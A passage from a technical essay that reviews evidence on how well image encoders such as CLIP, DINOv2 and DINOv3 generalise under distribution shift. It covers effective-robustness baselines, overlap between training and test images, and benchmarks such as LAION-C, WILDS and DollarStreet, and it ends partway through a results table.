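The measure depends on clean accuracy predicting shifted accuracy well for ordinary models. Miller, Taori and colleagues tested this on more than 3,000 trained models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They used the probit scale, which replaces the logit with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function and gives similar curves. For 219 ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2, the linear fit had an R² of 0.996. Neural networks, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers all followed the same line on a re-collected version of CIFAR-10. Changing the regularisation, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along that line.

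The choice between a linear and a logit scale matters a lot for today's encoders because they are more accurate than the models used to fit the older lines. Recht and colleagues' straight line for ImageNet-V2 (1.11 times clean accuracy, minus 20.2 points) predicts 77.9% for DINOv3, which scores 81.4%, an apparent effective robustness of 3.5 points. A logit line that agrees with theirs at 60% and 80% clean accuracy (slope 0.94, intercept −0.53) predicts 80.1%, which reduces the gap to 1.3 points. On this rough reconstruction, all nine encoders in the DINOv3 table are within 1.3 points of the prediction for V2, and for seven of them the gap is no larger than the sampling error. The encoders' large advantages are on other test sets.

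Taori and colleagues found slightly looser fits elsewhere, with an r² of 0.95 on ObjectNet. Averaging accuracy over several test sets can make a single line look more convincing than it should. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), for example, fits one line to the average accuracy over several ImageNet shifts. In such an average, AIMv2's advantage on sketches and EVA-CLIP's on ImageNet-A would partly offset each other.

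Miller and colleagues also report exceptions to the line. One is Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, a kind of noise that ImageNet-C also uses. Another is Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting breast cancer in tissue samples, whose test samples come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Pretraining can also move models to a different line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed the ordinary line on variants of CIFAR-10 and on satellite images, but not on photographs from wildlife cameras.

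Later work adds other exceptions. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compares accuracy on a majority group of images with accuracy on a minority group. When a misleading cue, such as a background, correlates with the class in the majority group, the relation between the two accuracies stays curved even on the probit scale. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) combines such a cue with wrong training labels. Clean and shifted accuracy rise together when few labels are wrong, but the relation reverses when many are, unless training stops before the model has memorised the wrong labels. This failure is less of a concern for frozen encoders, even though many ImageNet labels are wrong, because a linear probe with 4,096 features can't memorise arbitrary labels for 1.28 million photographs.

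*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for predicting accuracy without labelled shifted images, including one that uses how often pairs of models agree. The methods mostly worked on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. There is still no good replacement for a labelled test set when evaluating a new encoder on drawings or odd viewpoints.

### When the models have different training data

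A more basic objection is that clean ImageNet accuracy, the horizontal axis of the plot, measures ordinary performance well for a model trained on ImageNet but may underrate a model trained on other data. The second model's predicted accuracy on the shifted test set is then too low, so the model appears more robust than it is.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind the digit-and-vehicle experiment, showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that which models look more robust can depend on the choice of clean test set. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned pictures. To get a second clean test set, they matched YFCC captions to ImageNet class names and held out a balanced sample. With ImageNet as the clean set, the YFCC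 models were mostly above the line on ImageNet-V2 and looked more robust, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when YFCC was the clean set.

Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both clean accuracies at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b),

where x is accuracy on ImageNet and y is accuracy on the other clean set. The line becomes a plane. They fitted it to models trained on either dataset and on mixtures of the two, and repeated the exercise with LAION-15M, another set of captioned web pictures. These are the results for the LAION models:

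| Shifted set | Effective robustness, one clean set (points) | Two clean sets (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 6.0 | 0.0 |

Adding a second predictor raised the R² on ImageNet-R from 0.22 to 0.98, a larger gain than a second predictor usually brings. The plane also worked for models that were not used to fit it. For downloaded LAION models, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

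Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models used with text prompts are no more robust than standard classifiers. However, if LAION contains many drawings, accuracy on LAION partly measures how well a model recognises drawings, and controlling for it removes some of the ability that ImageNet-Sketch tests. The LAION model still gets more sketches right, but the two-set measure undermines the claim that this advantage comes from its training method rather than its training pictures.

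This problem should be smaller for frozen encoders with an ImageNet head than for CLIP with text prompts, because the head is trained on ImageNet, while prompted CLIP is not trained on ImageNet's labels. In the same study, fine-tuning on ImageNet removed the apparent advantage altogether, and fine-tuned LAION models averaged −1.3 points with one clean set. A frozen probe is somewhere between prompted CLIP and a fine-tuned model, because only its head has adapted to ImageNet.

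Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy is also hard to apply to the encoders people most want to compare. It requires a clean test set drawn from each model's training data. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that DINOv2's training collection gathered web images similar to known seed datasets, including ImageNet-1k, but that the list of seed datasets for DINOv3 is unpublished. Nobody outside Meta can build the second test set for DINOv3 without the training data or at least a good description of it.

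### When better clean accuracy means worse shifted accuracy

In most exceptions found so far, the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution performance fits loosely or is shifted. But in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where the line slopes downward, so that better in-distribution performance goes with worse out-of-distribution performance. Their main experiment used linear heads on frozen features.

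One study used ten DenseNet-121 networks that the Camelyon17 team had trained from different random starting points. It froze each network and refitted the last linear layer with ten random seeds, for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 heads. The seed made little difference, but in nearly all the networks, training the head for more epochs raised accuracy slightly on the hospitals in the training data and lowered it on the new hospital.

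The differences in clean accuracy were small, so they also fitted heads in groups of 24 with an extra penalty whenever two heads in a group responded to the same features. These heads covered a wider range of clean accuracy. Their shifted accuracy first rose with clean accuracy and then fell, so the best head for the new hospital was not the best one for the old hospitals.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model estimates a quantity from two signals. The first is reliable everywhere, with an error variance of 1. The second has an error variance of 1 on clean data but 9 on shifted data, as might happen with a stain colour that one hospital uses consistently and another does not. If the errors are independent and the model gives the second signal a weight w and the first a weight 1 − w, its error variance is

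(1 − w)² + w² on clean data, and (1 − w)² + 9w² on shifted data.

| Weight on the second signal | Clean error | Shifted error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

Putting a little weight on the second signal improves results on both clean and shifted data. Increasing the weight further keeps improving the clean results but makes the shifted results much worse. Training on clean data moves the weight towards 0.5, and choosing the head by clean accuracy means choosing the one in the bottom row.

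This contradicts a study by Wenzel and colleagues, who tested many architectures on many datasets and saw no such trade-off. Teney and colleagues reply that the earlier study's choice of models hid it. When they kept only their own ordinary heads trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, differences between the networks hid the falling trend within each one. The plot showed a vertical band instead, like one that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

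Another, less troubling explanation for the usual rising line is that most benchmarks contain only mild shifts. Teney and colleagues accept that mild shifts produce this line and expect falling trends mainly under stronger shifts. They did find inverse patterns, to different extents, in four of five further datasets. Shi and colleagues suggest computing effective robustness only where a line fits the baseline models well enough.

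Camelyon17 is a poor guide to how common the problem is on ImageNet's shifted sets, because it has two classes and an unusually erratic shift, and the diverse heads came from a method designed to produce them. But the experiment does show that higher clean accuracy can go with higher shifted accuracy across encoders and with lower shifted accuracy among the heads on any single encoder. A good fit across encoders is therefore no evidence that the head with the best clean accuracy is the best one for shifted images. Plotting both accuracies after every epoch, separately for each encoder, would show whether shifted accuracy falls as clean accuracy rises.

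### A baseline for frozen probes

The line from Taori and colleagues is the wrong baseline for a table of frozen encoders. They fitted it to complete classifiers from 2020 or earlier, whose features and heads were trained together on ImageNet's labels. If a frozen encoder scores five points above that line, the cause could be its pretraining data, training method, resolution or separately trained head.

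Fitting a line through the encoders in the results table doesn't work well either. For the nine encoders in the DINOv3 table, clean accuracy explains 95% of the variance on ImageNet-V2 and 77% on ObjectNet, on the logit scale. Without Franca, the weakest encoder, the ObjectNet figure drops to 57%, so that line depends too much on one point to be a good basis for calling an encoder robust. The comparison would also be circular, because a strong new encoder would raise the line used to judge it.

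A proper baseline consists of frozen encoders trained only on ImageNet-1k and tested with the same kind of head, rule for resolution and search over settings as the encoders under test. It needs encoders of many sizes and training methods to cover a wide range of clean accuracy. Training some of them on parts of ImageNet fills the lower end of that range with little compute. Taori and colleagues found that training on fewer images or classes lowered accuracy on ImageNet-V2 without changing effective robustness.

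"Trained only on ImageNet-1k" has to mean that no larger dataset had an indirect influence. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K*, trained small encoders on ImageNet's pictures alone, but taught them to reproduce the features of DINOv2, which had learned from 142 million pictures. They compared these encoders, called Proteus, with DeiT, a supervised transformer that also learned from a teacher network:

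| ViT-B encoder | Clean (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 83.4 | 50.7 | 36.0 | 29.6 | 46.1 |
| Proteus | 84.9 | 63.4 | 51.0 | 52.4 | 38.6 |

Proteus leads by 1.5 points on clean images and by 13 to 23 points on drawings and hard photographs. Its smaller patches may account for a little of this. Including Proteus in the baseline would raise the line and make DINOv2 appear less robust, because the line would partly reflect DINOv2's own ability. The smaller DINOv3 encoders don't belong in the baseline either, since they learned from the largest DINOv3 encoder.

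Each shifted set needs its own line, with clean accuracy measured on the classes in that set. The DINOv3 table gives clean accuracy only for all 1,000 classes, which is enough to prevent an exact calculation for ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A or ObjectNet. ImageNet-A also needs two line segments that meet at the accuracy of a ResNet-50, where the dataset's filter causes a bend.

A baseline trained only on ImageNet may also fall short of the clean accuracy of the encoders under test. If its best encoder reaches only 84%, a prediction for an encoder at 89% depends on the line staying straight. In the V2 calculation, a change of scale alone moved such a prediction by two points. A plot of the baseline encoders, with an uncertainty band for the line, shows readers how far the line has been extended.

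An outdated baseline can become uninformative, as it has in object detection. On COCO-O, a set of drawings, cluttered scenes and other difficult pictures, Siméoni and colleagues report a score of 66.4 and an effective robustness of 36.8 for a detector built on DINOv3, so the baseline predicted only 29.6. The detector scores slightly lower, 65.6, on the ordinary COCO pictures, which are meant to be easier. Three competing detectors in the table have effective robustness between 34.3 and 34.7. All four are so far above the baseline that the comparison mainly confirms they have little in common with the older models used to set it.

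## Whether the encoder has already seen such images

An ImageNet head is trained on few if any drawings, but the encoder may have been trained on millions. If so, a high score on ImageNet-Sketch is evidence that the encoder works on sketches, but not for the stronger claim that it works on kinds of images it never trained on. The best evidence on the stronger claim comes from researchers who removed part of the training data, trained again and measured how far accuracy fell.

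### Copies, styles and augmentations

Test images can overlap with an encoder's training data in four ways:

- The training data contains an exact copy of the test image.
- It contains a near-copy, such as the same picture cropped or resized.
- It contains other images of the same style. A drawing of a teapot may help an encoder with a drawing of a goldfish.
- The training code alters pictures in a way that resembles the test. Self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2 train on randomly blurred crops, for example, and ImageNet-C tests blur.

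Copies are the easiest to count. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for them in LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned web pictures. They called two images near-duplicates if the distance between their CLIP features was below 0.05, a rule that also catches exact copies. The table gives the number of test images with a near-duplicate in each training set:

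| Test set | Images | In LAION-400M | In ImageNet's training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 70 | 1,336 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 24 | 10 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 297 | 104 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 1,553 | 18 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 5 | 10 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

Copies can't explain much of CLIP's accuracy on any of these sets. On ImageNet-Sketch, where they are most common (3.1% of the images), a CLIP model trained on LAION got up to 69% of the duplicated sketches right, compared with 35% of the sketches without a similar counterpart. Even if copying caused that entire gap, the duplicates would add only about one point to the overall score. Clean accuracy has the same problem, because the head learns from near-duplicates of 2.7% of the validation photographs (right-hand column).

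Overlap through augmentations is harder to count. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 finding by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie that some augmentations proposed to increase robustness did well on ImageNet-C only because they resembled its corruptions. An encoder trained on blurred crops may likewise have a low error on blur but an ordinary error on fog, which only the separate errors for each corruption would show.

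### The source of CLIP's robustness

CLIP models lost about 6 points of accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, while most ImageNet classifiers lost 12. CLIP differed from those classifiers in several ways, so it was unclear which difference explained the gap. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of training images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which pulls the features of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

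"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. It then compared a network trained on the photographs with this text, as CLIP is, to one trained on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both had about the same effective robustness (accuracy on shifted test sets beyond what clean accuracy predicts), far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Adding OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

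Next they used different training images and almost no language. They took an encoder trained on YFCC-15M images without captions and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. This classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. Both were more robust than ImageNet-trained models of the same accuracy.

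More than a hundred variations of the prompts made no real difference to robustness, and neither did several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues had already found that the number of training images doesn't change effective robustness, so the remaining explanation is the kind of images used for training.

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that robustness depends on the captions as well as the training images. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a supervised classifier learns the grass more easily than the cow, because grass varies much less. Xue and colleagues prove, for simplified linear encoders, that a contrastive loss with detailed captions favours the cow instead, and that this advantage disappears if the captions are only class names. They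 support this by training CLIP models on captioned photographs. Flickr titles often contain little detail about the picture, so this could be compatible with Fang and colleagues' findings on ImageNet.

The dispute matters less for frozen encoders with a linear probe. Xue and colleagues point out that CLIP's advantage shrinks when a probe fitted on labelled images replaces the text prompts, because fitting the probe is supervised learning.

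Fang and colleagues did not establish why web pictures help. Varied photographs might teach an encoder features that carry over to drawings, or the encoder might have trained on drawings.

### Removing the most similar images

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP owes its scores to training images that closely resemble the test images. They started from a version of LAION with about 200 million images, after removing near-duplicates within it, and added ImageNet's training photographs. Then they pruned it as follows:

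1. Take a test image, such as a sketch of a goldfish, and find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set. Suppose the similarity is 0.6.
2. Delete every LAION picture whose similarity to the sketch is above 0.6.
3. Repeat this for every image in the test set.
4. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on what remains.

After pruning, no LAION picture is closer to a test image than ImageNet's closest picture is. These are the accuracies with text prompts:

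| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | none | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| pruned for all six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Pruning for all six sets changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points on four of them, with larger but still modest losses on drawings. An ImageNet-trained model with the same clean accuracy as the Sketch-pruned CLIP would get only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, about 30 points below CLIP. The researchers concluded that training images closely resembling the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's performance.

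This supports a claim about new pictures in a familiar style. CLIP recognised sketches without having trained on images very similar to them, but it had still trained on sketches. Pruning removed a drawing only if it was closer to some test image than every ImageNet picture was, so a drawing of a teapot in an unusual pose could stay. The researchers acknowledged this and said they did not claim to measure performance on unseen styles, which would require a way to find every drawing in LAION.

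### Removing every drawing

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions such as sketches, paintings and graphics. For the training labels, one of them sorted 19,000 LAION pictures by hand into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by whether a picture preserved fine texture. The team set the classifiers strictly enough that 98% of the validation images they selected for a category belonged in it.

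The strict classifiers, applied to the data from 2023, found about 16 million clear renditions in LAION before pruning and about 12 million after pruning for all six test sets. About three quarters of the renditions had therefore stayed in the training data, which explains why the pruning did so little damage.

The team then selected 57 million clear photographs, a set they call LAION-Natural, and trained CLIP on those alone. For comparison, they trained it on 57 million random LAION pictures and on a mixture in which renditions replaced 13 million of the photographs. The scores are averages over five photographic test sets and seven sets of renditions, after removing test images of the wrong or an unclear style:

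| Training data (57 million images) | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| random LAION pictures | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| photographs with 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on drawings when it was trained without them. Its accuracy on photographs was slightly higher than when it was trained on random pictures, so it had not become worse in general. The relative loss was similar at every dataset size from 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that adding more photographs would close the gap.

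Leaving out the ambiguous pictures does not explain the loss well, because the mixture left them out too, and adding clear renditions was enough to restore accuracy. The photographic set probably still contains a few drawings that the classifiers missed, which would make the measured loss too small.

The result therefore supports the claim that CLIP works on drawings, but contradicts the claim that it would do nearly as well without training on any. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, however, the model trained only on photographs was as robust for its clean accuracy as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Drawings in the training data therefore can't explain CLIP's advantage on those sets, though unusual photographs might.

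Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for other training methods, partly because Fang and colleagues found that the loss function mattered little. That is plausible but untested for a frozen encoder with an ImageNet head. CLIP's captions can link a drawn goldfish to a photographed one, because both may come with the word "goldfish". DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn without captions, and the head learns almost only from photographs, so the head can recognise the drawing only if the encoder gives both pictures similar features. Training on drawings may help the encoder do this, but it doesn't give the two pictures a shared label, as captions can.

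### How DINOv2 and DINOv3 collected their images

The DINO encoders' developers chose much of the training data for its resemblance to ImageNet. For *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) started with 1.2 billion web images. They removed near-duplicates and any near-copies of test or validation images from the benchmarks in their paper. Then they used an encoder trained on ImageNet-22k to find the web images closest to those in curated datasets. For large datasets they retrieved the nearest neighbours of every image, and for small ones they sampled web images from the clusters in which the dataset's images fell.

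*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) reproduces the list of sources, from which one can work out how much of the final collection of 142 million images goes back to ImageNet:

| Source | Images (millions) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-22k itself | 14.2 |
| web images retrieved for ImageNet-22k | 56.8 |
| web images retrieved for ImageNet-1k's training set | 41.0 |
| everything else | about 30 |

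ImageNet and its web neighbours make up about 79% of the total. Oquab and colleagues describe four neighbours per image as typical, which matches ImageNet-22k, but ImageNet-1k has exactly 32 for every training photograph.

Calling ImageNet-V2 out-of-distribution for DINOv2 is therefore odd, because it consists of web photographs of ImageNet's classes, the same kind of image that the retrieval step selected for training. Removing near-copies keeps the encoder from training on the test images, but similar images remain in the training set.

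Whether the encoder has seen drawings is less clear. The searches started mostly from photographs, so they probably favoured them. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images, or about 5,000, are renditions. Retrieving 32 neighbours for each could have added about 160,000 more, and ImageNet-22k may have contributed others.

Siméoni and colleagues chose some of DINOv3's training images by retrieval and many more by clustering, which spreads the selection across the visual concepts in their pool of Instagram pictures. Clustering should cover more styles than a search that starts from ImageNet. DINOv3's 10-point lead over DINOv2 on ImageNet-R could come from more drawings in the training data, a network about six times as large, or changes in training. Running the rendition classifiers over both models' training sets would at least show whether the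 share of drawings had grown.

*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) continues the practice, following the DINOv2 recipe with a pool of 2 billion images. Its starting datasets again include ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k, along with ADE20K and Cityscapes, two common benchmarks for labelling every pixel of a scene. The paper describes the starting datasets as chosen to cover a wide range of later tasks. This is a sensible way to build a useful encoder, but it makes good scores on those tasks weaker evidence of generalisation. A results table for such an encoder should label the test images as shifted relative to the head's training data, and leave open whether they are new to the encoder.

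### Distortions that hardly exist on the web

Another approach is to keep the encoder unchanged and make test images that its training data is unlikely to contain. Li and colleagues argue that web-trained models need such images because noise, blur and compression damage are common online. Their test set, LAION-C, applies six artificial distortions at five strengths to ImageNet validation photographs. It groups 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can take the same test. The set has about 131,000 images.

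Nineteen students each viewed 600 distorted pictures, for 2.5 seconds apiece, and then had 2 seconds to pick one of the 16 classes. The table compares the best human score on each distortion with the best of 16 image classifiers, averaged over the five strengths:

| Distortion | What happens to the picture | Best human (%) | Best classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | other pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 58.0 | 53.6 |
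| Glitched | regions slide sideways and the colours separate | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | short strokes of average colour replace the detail | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Geometric shapes | up to 1,000 shapes cover it | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | up to 1,200 small patches of other photographs cover it | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | alternate squares become lighter and darker | 63.4 | 98.6 |

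The first three rows are effectively ties. Each student saw only two of the distortions, with about 300 pictures of each, so a human score near 58% has a margin of error of almost 6 points. The classifiers' leads in the last three rows are much too large to be due to chance. Averaged over all six distortions, the best classifier, a large model called EVA, scored 67.5%. The best human scores averaged 55.2%, and the average participant scored 47.0%. Guessing would give about 6%.

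Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C's distortions are less familiar to models trained on LAION than ImageNet-C's are. First, they easily found LAION pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions by searching for the corruptions' names. Second, models did much worse on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. Third, the FID, a measure of the distance between two sets of image features, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C but only about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

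This evidence is not conclusive. A distortion can be difficult simply because it hides the object, and at the highest strength the stickers cover 92% of it. The FID compares whole collections, so LAION could still contain some similar pictures even when the FID is large. Still, photographs covered by a thousand random shapes are rare online, and LAION-C is clearly less familiar to these models than ImageNet-C is.

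Li and colleagues fine-tuned a web-trained vision transformer on about 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. The experiment shows how much a robustness score can reflect exposure to the distortion, although web training gives an encoder far less concentrated exposure to ImageNet-C's corruptions.

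LAION-C gives better evidence than ImageNet-C that some models generalise to unseen kinds of damage. That evidence is weakest for stickers and shapes, which, along with the checkerboard, are where the classifiers beat people most clearly. EVA is trained partly by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may help with covered objects. If so, this is another case where the alterations used in training resemble those in the test. Li and colleagues also suspect that models recognise heavily covered pictures from whatever background remains visible, which would be impressive but not the same as recognising the object.

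Web training doesn't guarantee a good score either. Among classifiers with about 85.5% clean accuracy, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet-21k reached 47.1% on LAION-C, while one pretrained with CLIP on LAION reached 36.4%. The CLIP model uses larger image patches, which may account for some of the gap.

These were complete classifiers, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, so their scores don't apply to frozen encoders. A frozen encoder would be easy to test, because an existing ImageNet head works without refitting if the code averages its class probabilities within each of the 16 groups. LAION-C is also almost thirty times smaller than ImageNet-C.

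### Broad training data as a route to robustness

Someone who needs to sort scanned drawings has little reason to care whether the encoder was trained on drawings. If DINOv3 recognises 91% of the pictures in ImageNet-R, that is useful however it learned to do so. Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They found that training data improved robustness more than the other factors they tested, and recommend that researchers put more effort into designing datasets.

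The retraining experiments from 2024 support this advice. Replacing 13 million of 57 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on renditions. This shows that learning transfers between styles, although photographs alone were a poor substitute for renditions.

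However, this reply only covers shifts that someone anticipated or that the web happens to contain. A hospital with a new type of scanner, or a factory whose camera fails in an unusual way, needs the stronger kind of generalisation. For them, a web-trained encoder's score on ImageNet-Sketch is poor evidence, and LAION-C or a test on their own images is better.

The most informative experiment for frozen encoders would be to train one DINOv2-style encoder on LAION-Natural and another on a random LAION sample of the same size, fit an ImageNet head on each, and compare them on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues have said they will publish the image sets and the cleaned test sets, so most of the work would be training the two encoders.

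## Whether the scores carry over to other shifts and uses

Someone choosing an encoder for a hospital or a wildlife survey seldom has labelled images from every scanner or camera it will be used with, so they have to rely on published scores on sets such as ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The evidence is mixed on whether the encoder that scores higher on these sets will also be the better choice for the new images. There is only poor evidence that the size of a drop carries over, for example that an encoder that loses ten points on the published sets will lose about ten on the new ones.

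### New cameras, hospitals and regions

WILDS is a collection of datasets whose shifts come from the way people gather data in practice. A model trains on images from some cameras or hospitals, and its shifted test images come from others. Yu and colleagues include four of its image datasets in their benchmark and list their sizes:

| Dataset | Task | What changes | Training images | Shifted test images |
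|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | name the animal (182 classes) | camera location | 129,809 | 42,791 |
| FMoW | classify a satellite image (62 classes) | year and region | 76,863 | 22,108 |
| Camelyon17 | detect tumour tissue (2 classes) | hospital | 302,436 | 85,054 |
| RxRx1 | identify the genetic treatment of cells (1,139 classes) | laboratory batch | 40,612 | 34,432 |

An ImageNet head has no outputs for tumours or treated cells, so each WILDS dataset needs a new head, fitted on its own training images. Evaluating on WILDS therefore tests the encoder on a new task and a shift at the same time.

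Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest study of such shifts, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They adapted nine networks pretrained on ImageNet to one dataset at a time, then tested them on other datasets with the same classes. Their 36 datasets, some from WILDS, gave 172 pairs of a training set and a shifted test set. In total, they adapted more than 31,000 versions of these networks, retraining all the weights in some and only the head in others.

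When they plotted shifted accuracy against clean accuracy for each pair, they found four typical patterns:

- a rising line, like the one that ImageNet models follow on ImageNet-V2
- a vertical line, where networks with almost the same clean accuracy (usually close to 100%) differ widely on the shifted images
- a flat line near zero, where nothing carries over
- a shapeless cloud.

When errors were averaged over all the pairs, the nine networks ranked almost the same on clean and shifted images. DeiT had the lowest error on both clean images (10.1%) and shifted ones (36.4%), and DenseNet had the highest on both (14.5% and 44.3%). But where the plots showed a vertical line, the order of the networks seemed largely random from one pair to the next. The average ranking is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing an encoder for many tasks, but a much weaker one for a single task.

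Wenzel and colleagues also checked whether scores on ImageNet's shifted sets help predict results on other shifts. For each pair, they computed a measure similar to effective robustness and looked for other scores that correlate with it. Clean ImageNet accuracy was among the scores that correlated best. Scores on ImageNet's shifted sets and accuracy on artificially corrupted images added little beyond that.

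I doubt that the result on ImageNet's shifted sets extends to current encoders. For the nine networks, accuracy on those sets followed clean ImageNet accuracy almost perfectly, so the shifted scores added almost no information. The encoders in the DINOv3 table score similarly on clean images but very differently on ObjectNet. Their shifted scores could well predict something that clean accuracy doesn't, but a 2022 study of ImageNet-pretrained networks can't establish whether they do.

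The best predictor in the study was accuracy on other real shifted datasets for the same task. A team with labelled scans from three hospitals can therefore fit the head on scans from two of them and compare encoders on scans from the third.

### Household objects around the world

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 models, including CLIP and DINOv2, on photographs that households took of their own belongings. The photographs came from DollarStreet, which has about 38,000 from 54 countries, and GeoDE, which has about 61,000 from six world regions. The researchers mapped the classes of both sets to ImageNet's so that they could test classifiers with an ImageNet head without refitting them.

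For each test set, they fitted a straight line through the accuracies of all the models. The slope is the number of points that models gain on the test set for each extra point on ImageNet:

| Test set | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| DollarStreet | 0.53 | 0.93 |

The R² of 0.93 means that models with better ImageNet accuracy were usually better on DollarStreet too. The fit is even tighter than on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, so the broad ranking carries over well. (With models of such varied quality, a high R² still leaves room for two close competitors to swap places.)

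The size of the differences between models does not carry over. According to these lines, two models that are 10 points apart on ImageNet are about 15 points apart on ObjectNet and only 5 on DollarStreet. Richards and colleagues call the ratio of the two slopes the progress gap, which is 2.8 for ObjectNet. The ratio depends partly on how hard each test was for the weakest models, because there is less to gain on a set where they already did fairly well. Whatever the cause, a buyer who sees a 15-point lead on ObjectNet can expect a smaller lead on ordinary kitchens and bathrooms.

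Average accuracy also hides differences between regions. The researchers define geographic disparity as the largest gap between any two regions,

disparity = max |Pᵢ − Pⱼ|,

where Pᵢ is accuracy in region i. On DollarStreet, the largest gap is between Europe and Africa. It averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE the corresponding figures were 5.0 and 6.5.

The results of Richards and colleagues support the conclusion that ten years of better ImageNet scores did not shrink the accuracy gap between regions. On DollarStreet, accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa, while on GeoDE the regions improved at more similar rates. Richards and colleagues stress that the DollarStreet gap more than tripled from the weakest models to the best, which is true but a little misleading, because a model that is bad everywhere can't have a large gap.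 The best CLIP model's gap is 2.5 points wider than the average ResNet's.

In an early experiment, retraining only the last layer of a model on more representative photographs cut the disparity on both sets by more than two thirds. If this result holds up, much of the gap was due to the last layer and not the features, as in Shi and colleagues' experiment with digits and vehicles.

### Current encoders on WILDS

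For newer encoders there is a little evidence in the work of Odonnat and colleagues, whose 18 datasets include iWildCam and RxRx1. These are the results for encoders with about 300 million weights, with a probe on either the usual final output or the last activation (the widened vector inside the last block):

| Encoder | iWildCam, final output (%) | iWildCam, last activation (%) | RxRx1, final output (%) |
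|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 62.8 | 66.3 | 2.1 |
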